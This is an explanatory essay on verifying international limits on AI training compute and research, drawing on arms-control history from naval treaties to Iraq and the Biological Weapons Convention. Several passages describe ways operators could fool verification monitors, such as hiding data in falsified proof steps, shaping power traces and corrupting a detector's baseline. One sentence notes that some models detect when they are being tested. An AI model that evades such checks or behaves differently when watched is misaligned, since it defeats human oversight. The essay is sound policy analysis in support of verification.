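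Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre couldn't pass their test during a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to beat it. Such methods can shrink the data that machines need to exchange, but they would have to shrink it by a factor of millions. If the argument is right, it would remove the main objection to recomputation. The test is less informative about small models, or about the use of permitted inference to generate material for training elsewhere.

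### Proving it with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed computer. The operator would produce a mathematical proof that a particular output came from a model it had committed to earlier, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights. Most people who write about these proofs dismiss them as requiring too much computation. In an informal test on very small models in 2026, generating the proof for one token took over a million times as long as generating the token.

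That overhead is less of a problem than it looks, because the operator only needs to prove the outputs that the verifier picks. If it set aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs, it could prove one token in every billion. An operator who falsified more than about a billion tokens would then probably get caught, and that many tokens amount to only a few gigabytes of hidden communication.

Discussion of that estimate led to two corrections. Some specialists said that each proof would have to cover all the earlier tokens in a conversation, which would multiply the computation needed by about 10,000 for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The operator could avoid this by publishing hashes of the model's intermediate results, so that each proof covered only one step. But a false step could then carry about 30 kilobytes of hidden data, and a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes. That is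 enough for about 30 full updates to a trillion-parameter model, far fewer than in a normal training run but no longer negligible.

These figures may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) describes a new proof system called FlashProve, and the company says such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. FlashProve would show a customer that a reply came from the promised model. To check that the chips had done nothing else, a treaty verifier would still need taps or some other full record of the traffic. Errors in the proof software are another risk, since mistakes in earlier systems let people prove false statements undetected.

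### Whose hardware to trust

Many AI chips already have security features that could provide some of this evidence. A chip can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and use a secret key to sign a statement identifying the program. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this approach as close to ready. Cloud companies sell the underlying technology but mostly haven't built it into their AI services, and a regulator could require them to do so within two or three years.

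A statement signed by a chip might satisfy a government checking its own companies. China would have more reason to doubt one signed by an American chip, because Nvidia or the US government might have kept a copy of the key, which would let them forge the signature. Researchers have also repeatedly broken trusted execution environments.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. The processor would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much calculation and which data went into it. A verifier could follow the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began and add up the total FLOP used to produce a finished model. This would be ideal for enforcing a threshold if both sides could trust the extra processor. The design is still at an early stage.

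That trust may be impossible to establish by inspection. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The circuit layout stayed the same, so the change would have been hard to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

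Sensors outside the chip are one way around this, because they don't depend on what the chip reports about itself. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a current sensor to a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A detector built only from examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, typically within three seconds.

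The results are impressive for such a cheap sensor, but they come from a small experiment. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour unless the verifier combined the readings in some way. The program can also miss forbidden work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording examples of permitted work, the program learns to accept training as normal and raises no alarm. The experiment tested only five disguises, and another informal experiment showed that an operator can make the power use of a training run follow almost any curve it likes.

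Cankaya's design is meant for states that do not trust each other's electronics. Each state would trust only a small device of its own and would use simple optical parts to watch the other's device. For example, the verifier builds the tap, and the operator worries that it will send out secrets along with the hashes. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that they contain nothing extra.

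The tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, the operator's equipment turns the signal into electricity and back into light, and sends it on in batches. The operator could alter the hashes in the process, so another splitter returns a copy for comparison. The sealed computer works similarly. Each side installs its own machine, both machines do the same calculation, and a result leaves the room only if their results match. Both sides need to trust only parts such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which contain no computing circuits and which inspectors can take apart.

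This arrangement would make verification possible without first solving the problem of trusted chips, but it still depends on guards, cameras and inspectors to prevent anyone from tampering with the cables. A dishonest device could also disagree on purpose, and each disagreement would leak one bit of information, so the two sides would have to settle how many disagreements to tolerate. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft for experts to criticise and doesn't cover how to install it securely.

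### Checking training that the rules allow

Most of these methods assume that a site does no training. A cap allows runs below the threshold, so the verifier would also have to check that a declared run happened as described and stayed within the limit.

A developer could save copies of the model at intervals and let the verifier rerun the training between some of them. However, the developer could invent a false training history. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could make this harder by requiring the developer to use the training data in a verifiably random order, or by replacing some of the data and checking whether the result changes as it should. Compute accounting also limits how many operations the developer could have spent on the forgery. Random sampling is weaker here than it is for inference, because a false history might contain errors only at a few points where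 its pieces join, that a random sample could miss.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputes the common view that cryptographic proofs of training are impractical for the largest models. Most researchers seem to be working on the easier problem of verifying inference for now. Plan A recommends starting with inference alone and adding verified training later. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) cautions against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into that approach, but accepts that verifying training is arguably harder. If verified training never becomes possible, governments that want to permit some training will have no reliable way to do it.

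### How soon the tools could be ready

Disconnecting fast cables and limiting traffic look feasible to Clymer, who considered what governments could build securely with a year's notice. Recomputation is probably feasible, though perhaps not with the accuracy it needs. Checking that permitted work accounts for most of a machine's compute or memory is probably feasible too. Clymer was less sure about memory wipes, because they would have to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. The original essay left open whether any quickly installed system would work. In a more hopeful later note, Clymer judged that developing such measures at short notice was feasible and that prototypes of some would probably appear within months.

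Other supporters go further. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* presents political will as the main obstacle, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Cankaya aims for a system that governments could install in weeks or months, mostly from parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

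Those timetables give a determined opponent little time to adapt. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that got around the strictest measures, if they could do it at all. That might give governments enough time to build sturdier measures. But if AI systems were already doing most of the research when an agreement began, they might find such methods much faster, and Clymer offers no assurance that the measures would hold.

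The field is growing from a very small base. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes an early workshop on treaty verification with about 40 participants. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader meeting in May 2026 on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

Tests on real equipment have begun, but on racks rather than whole data centres. In August 2026 Amodo was building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

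## Research that leaves few physical traces

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on training compute protects less each year, even if monitors account for every chip. The MIRI draft treaty therefore also restricts research into such algorithms. Much of that research is done by people thinking, writing code and running experiments on a few chips.

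### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Researchers measure an improvement by the compute it saves. If a developer can match an old model's performance with a tenth of the operations, the gain is tenfold. It may come from a better network design, a better way of adjusting the weights or better training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a run that takes N chips today will, after t years, take

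N / gᵗ

chips for the same length of time. At a threefold fall each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 after three years. It would drop below 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest site that satellites can usually find, after about two years and a month.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that as training methods become more efficient, states have to keep lowering the limit on declared runs, and eventually somebody could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to require monitoring. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough, limits on compute would probably stop working. Barnett rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of chips as only difficult to reverse. A government that confiscates chips still can't make researchers forget a method.

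### How fast the need is falling

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress in language models has been about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources that estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or roughly three- to fourfold progress a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

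Some newer estimates are much higher. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly later developers can match a level others have already reached. That is probably the more relevant measure for a covert team copying existing models, but less relevant for one trying to overtake them.

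The table starts from a run that needs 100,000 chips today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 | Fewer than 1 | 7 months |

The "fewer than 1" is a good reason not to extend the highest estimate for three years. All the estimates have weak foundations, though. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly full marks on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Some trend lines therefore rest on a handful of models, and one implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year. Ho also says that an earlier paper of his wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given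 time. Correcting this might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training.

### Whether small teams share in the gains

A covert team would benefit less if the best methods only helped much in very large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the compute needed for a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

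In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models. They altered one feature of a small model at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and the reduction hardly changed with scale.

They then compared the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extended that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, and estimated that the switch to early transformers had cut the compute needed 352-fold. A better rule for balancing model size against training data cut it another 3.7-fold. On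 a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct. In small runs, all the gains they could find added up to less than 100-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

If this is right, a limit on compute would also slow improvements in algorithms. It would make good ideas harder to recognise too, because a method that works very well at scale may look ordinary in a small test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly reports that advances that depend on scale either did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse.

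But the small runs in this research use only about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% of its rated speed could perform in 25 seconds. The large gains appear by about 10²² FLOP. The biggest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could reach that in about 18 days at the same speed, and a hidden site with 1,000 chips could perform a hundred times as much computation in a month. The findings are therefore much less reassuring about a government than about hobbyists.

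The large gains are also an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain a large part of recent progress. Ho points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a cap, they might look for methods suited to small ones.

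Individual inventions also provide evidence that research doesn't need a great deal of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two families of open models, Llama and DeepSeek. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, and a quarter needed almost no computation to test. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, and one H100 could repeat them in 28 hours. Researchers therefore needed very little compute to discover the transformer, the most valuable scale-dependent method in Gundlach and colleagues' study, although it took much larger runs to show how valuable it was.

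Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the study counts only published experiments and leaves out failures and most later testing of ideas at scale. Compute requirements are also rising, and if the trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A site of that size is easier to find than a single machine, but it is still hard to tell apart from a hotel in overhead images.

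### What would make a research ban checkable

Aaron Scher of MIRI, who was lead author on the institute's draft treaty, addresses this question in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* but does not say which research states should forbid. Possible violators include a secret state project, an AI company that generally obeys the law, and an academic who objects to the ban.

Some features of AI research would help a verifier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to be sure an idea works has to use more chips, which makes the team easier to notice. Few people can advance the frontier, and criminal penalties would deter most of them and their investors. Scher's speculative estimate is that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but criminal penalties would do little to deter a secret project run by the state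 itself.

Many experiments need little hardware, which makes verification harder. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100 chips in the world. Automation could make covert research even harder to detect. A covert team now needs both experts and chips, but if AI systems could do the research themselves, it would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. However, governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor people without raising the same legal and moral objections.

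Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, having already discarded the least promising.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small project leaves little evidence |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans | Undeclared teams escape them |
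| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, lists of approved models | Hidden chips escape them, and the tools need work |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing models that can do AI research, securing existing algorithms | They prevent violations but don't detect them |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best sources on covert projects. Rewards could follow the model of the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement might also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. For searches, negotiators could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal. No member has used that power, so it is unclear how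 a government with something to hide would respond.

Reviewing the code for training runs in declared data centres could catch a covert team that discovered a better method on a few hidden chips but needed a large cluster to exploit it. If reviewers found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would have grounds to ask where it came from. A team with enough hidden chips for the full run could avoid the review.

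Interviews, whistleblower channels, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements of compliance could start soon, though Scher thinks a competent cheat would sign a false statement. Most checks on chip use need substantial research first. Inspectors can't yet reliably prove which data trained a model, and enforcing a list of approved models would require chips that can prove which model they are running. The nearest precedent is copy protection for digital media, which has a poor record. Testing models for unexplained gains in ability is also difficult, because some models detect that they are being tested. Polygraphs are already compulsory for CIA staff, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher would still use them, but would treat the results only as a reason to investigate further.

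Scher warns that some verification mechanisms may prove undesirable but does not say which. Without safeguards, governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The most obvious candidates seem to be monitoring software on researchers' computers and workplace bans on personal phones. Scher is uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify.

### Tracking the researchers

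Experts are scarcer than small clusters, so a verifier might do better to monitor researchers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests tracking them and interviewing them regularly about their work. Estimates of how many people this would involve range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Quarterly interviews with 30,000 researchers would mean 120,000 interviews a year. An interviewer who did two a day for 220 days could complete 440, so fewer than 300 interviewers would be enough. Tracking could also expose a secret programme when it recruits, since people might notice if several leading researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing.

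Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee interviews by foreign inspectors to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But someone working on a covert state programme would be unlikely to admit it in front of the government that runs it. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research.

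Tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong would have to account for their work to officials, some of them foreign, for as long as the agreement lasted. If researchers began moving abroad, governments would be tempted to restrict their travel. Reviewing papers before publication would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States, although American law already treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it. In a country that already keeps its scientists under surveillance, a treaty would give the government a respectable reason to continue. These harms might be justified if tracking worked, but automated research would make it much less useful.

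### Publishing everything

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow AI development without stopping it. The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would immediately make public almost all algorithms, code and experiments at the leading laboratories, while keeping model weights and some data secret. Companies couldn't hide a breakthrough, and they would have less reason to race for one that their rivals would see at once. Independent experts could also check the companies' safety claims.

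A staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, similarly argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that once people agreed a practice was dangerous, it would be "almost trivial" to see whether a company was following it. The writer concedes that this would wipe out valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China. Checking would also be easy only at laboratories inside the system.

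Critics object that publication would give every advance to any covert programme. The scenario acknowledges this problem in a passage quoted in *AI 2040*, in which researchers get close to a model that learns on the job and the news spreads around the world. The breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

The AI Futures Project replies that research would leak even under secrecy. It guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would reach outsiders under full openness, 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary but could go home, and 14% if they were kept on site and could not communicate with anyone outside. The group calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. If the estimates are about right, full openness would give away only about 20 percentage points more than the middle option, but about 53 more than the strictest.

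The other defence is the plan's limit on new algorithms, which would leave less to leak. The group considers badly designed regulation a greater danger than covert projects. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, it sees about a 10% chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

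In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one critic wanted to restrict new knowledge to researchers with security clearances, punish anyone who passed it on, and have American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and each could use it in secret. The critic replied that delay would still be worthwhile.

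A third participant would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, guessing that this might gain 15 to 30 years. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms. Inspectors could count factories and chips instead of policing ideas, but as algorithms improved, fewer and fewer chips would be enough to matter.

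## The trade-off between proving compliance and exposing secrets

An inspector who enters a data centre to count its chips also sees how the owner has wired, cooled and guarded it. Many of the checks described so far have this drawback, because access that would reassure a rival could also help it copy a technology or plan an attack. States have faced the same difficulty with warships, missiles and biological weapons, and it may be one reason they have so rarely agreed to limit these weapons.

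### Why two willing states can fail to reach a deal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Armed forces consumed about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, and two rivals could in principle save money by negotiating the outcome they expect an arms race to produce. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because an honest state could let its rival inspect it.

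One explanation for why arms races continue is that inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. The inspecting state can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns, because it might gain more by using the information than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state therefore restricts access, its rival can't tell whether it is complying, and the arms race goes on.

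In their model, one state decides whether to arm secretly and the other tries to catch it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as

λG − k ≤ S[λ + τ(1 − λ)].

Here k is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is its chance of success, and G is the gain if it succeeds. S is the value of the benefits the state would lose if it were exposed, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt before it succeeds.

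Suppose a state would lose 1 unit by attempting to cheat, have a 10% chance of gaining 50, and lose 10 if exposed. Cheating is then worthwhile unless monitors have at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If satellites and spies provide only a 20% chance, the state would have to admit inspectors to make its promise to comply believable. If the gain were only 25, a 6% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and nobody would need inspectors.

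The model also sets an upper limit on access. The more the observer sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and past some point it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the agreement. In the example, a deal requires enough access to give a 33% chance of detection. If the observer would be tempted to break the agreement with the access that gives a 30% chance, no level of access satisfies both sides.

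In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. The observing state would see any violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. This result assumes that a state can't arm very far between observations, which is reasonable for battleships but less so for a large data centre, which could break a strict training limit within hours.

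The model also represents access as a single number, but real agreements offer more choices. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, scores 31 arms-control agreements on six features of verification, including how deep inspectors can go, whether they are independent, and whether inspections happen automatically or on request. Negotiators may be able to gain assurance from one feature while making concessions on another.

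### The evidence from two arms races

The great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one.

The same governments never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so inspectors would have had to go inside. Allied inspectors had done this in defeated Germany, apparently successfully, and France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement. Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Such exposure would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

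In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities anywhere and at any time. American officials then decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into some of their most sensitive factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles, allowed only more limited inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

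These cases fit the argument well, but they don't show how often the trade-off is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

Governments may also have little interest in limits. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to see what would create momentum for nuclear talks, even before governments have to balance inspection against security. Other scholars blame domestic hawks. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements because the trade-off keeps monitoring too weak to satisfy them. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, it finds that uncertainty from a change of leader or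 social unrest can make an agreement possible.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created an inspection body, UNSCOM, to work alongside the IAEA, and kept economic sanctions in force in the meantime. At first, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, and much of this came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many banned weapons in 1991, without inspectors present or adequate records.

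After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, found that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraq had kept obstructing inspectors for years after it had little left to hide.

Drawing heavily on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspections to Saddam's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but a search would also have shown how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office had the job of both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping him alive. Almost all the visits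 that Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting himself. The UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not resume their search until November 2002. In January 2003 their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had not given convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991, as it claimed. The inspectors had found no active weapons programme when the United States invaded in March.

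Iraq had to prove it had no banned weapons programme to a government that expected to find no evidence whether or not one existed. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had hidden its work well before, so they would not have been surprised if it had done so again. In these conditions, a clean search is weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, a government that starts out 80% sure of a hidden programme, and thinks inspectors would find a real one only 10% of the time, should still be 78% sure after they find nothing.

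The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that no inspections could have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman counter that enough inspectors could have watched every suspect site continuously for far less than the war cost, and that the Iraq Survey Group later settled the question at modest expense. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Saddam could hardly have offered the same access and expected to stay in power.

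The lack of proof and the fear of espionage made each other worse. Good records might have let Iraq account for its weapons on paper, but it lacked them, and the main alternative was to open the places where Saddam was most vulnerable.

Coe and Vaynman go further and say that, without the trade-off, the United States could have reassured itself and there would have been no war. That is hard to establish, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and a clean report would not have changed his plan to restart his weapons programmes. Still, the case shows why a refusal is poor evidence of cheating. If a state turned inspectors away from a data centre, the building might contain a forbidden training run or an intelligence service's computers.

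A neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. UNSCOM was meant to be independent of any one government, but its infiltration shows how fragile such an arrangement can be. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, nevertheless find that agreements between adversaries rely disproportionately on inspections by institutions, and infer that an institution's credibility matters. An AI inspectorate would need to be credible to both Washington and Beijing, and each would have a strong reason to recruit its staff as spies.

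### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

The trade-off is much worse for some weapons than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two properties, which it assesses for 24 military technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it from one to the other. A verifier who can't tell the uses apart from outside needs closer access.

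Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, determines how much damage an inspector's access could do. Someone inspecting a drone factory for banned armed models could also learn about other military drones, wartime production capacity and the power systems of commercial drones. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about anything except nuclear energy.

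| Technology | Can an outsider tell the uses apart? | What else would an inspector see? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, 1970s | Yes, mostly from space | Little beyond strategic forces | Limits without inspections |
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Other ships and shipyards | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear material | No | Little beyond the nuclear industry | Limits with intrusive inspections |
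| Satellites since 1970 | No | Military and commercial space systems | No ban on anti-satellite weapons |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Medicine, farming and industry | A ban without inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last two rows a "dead zone", where verification needs deep access that states can't safely grant. The satellite case is especially good evidence because the same rivals concluded missile treaties, including the INF Treaty, in the same period. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, but the talks failed. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American space systems.

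States sometimes accept a risk of industrial espionage. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal commercial nuclear secrets. But they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

### Missiles that satellites could count

In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The United States already had spy satellites and knew where the main Soviet space facilities were. However, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

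By the early 1970s, space rockets had diverged from military missiles. They had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, while the military was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits in 1972 that each side could check with its own satellites.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this success. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the changes in the rockets, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the difference to the rockets' designs and launch facilities. Both changes probably helped. For AI, the second explanation is more encouraging, because it suggests governments might make a technology easier to verify by changing how they build and deploy it. For example, if they confined inference to racks with slow connections to one another, a data centre equipped for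 training would be easier to recognise.

SALT I capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides later put several warheads on single missiles. A cap on training compute has a similar weakness, since developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

### A ban on biological weapons with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the first signatories, had a veto.

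The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it from outside the country. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

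Negotiators began work on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. Their draft would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them, and submit to investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the proposed access was too limited to catch a determined cheat but would still put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk, an instance of the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model.

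The properties of biotechnology don't fully explain the failure, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that agreements in the dead zone will fail, and they count the convention as support because verification problems left it badly flawed. But if both an absent treaty and an unverified one count as support, few outcomes could refute the theory. The Soviet programme is more persuasive evidence, because the state hid forbidden work behind a civilian industry for many years.

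### Where AI chips belong

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military AI will look like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. They also argue that AI will spread through so many weapons and products that states will be afraid to reveal how it works.

This forecast is about military uses of AI, but most proposals for limiting compute apply regardless of who uses a model. A cap on training forbids large runs by armies and private companies alike. The verifier has to establish how much computation a run used, which is easier than finding out what the model is for. The data set also leaves out microprocessors, since a chip is not a weapon by itself. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states have never agreed to limit such components, but suggest that this may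 be because states had little to gain from doing so.

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places large clusters of AI chips somewhere between missiles and biology as a verification problem. Outsiders have a fair chance of seeing them. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists, spies and soldiers, and the data needed to check one training run could expose other users' work.

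Whether verifying limits on AI chips is more like verifying limits on missiles or on biological weapons depends largely on where the cap is set. A loose cap is closer to the missile case, because only sites large enough for satellites to find could break it quickly. Under a strict cap, verifiers would also have to look for small sites, which would require the kind of searches that states refused to accept for biological weapons. As algorithms improve, the same capabilities need less computing power, so small sites matter more and the problem gradually becomes more like that of biological weapons.

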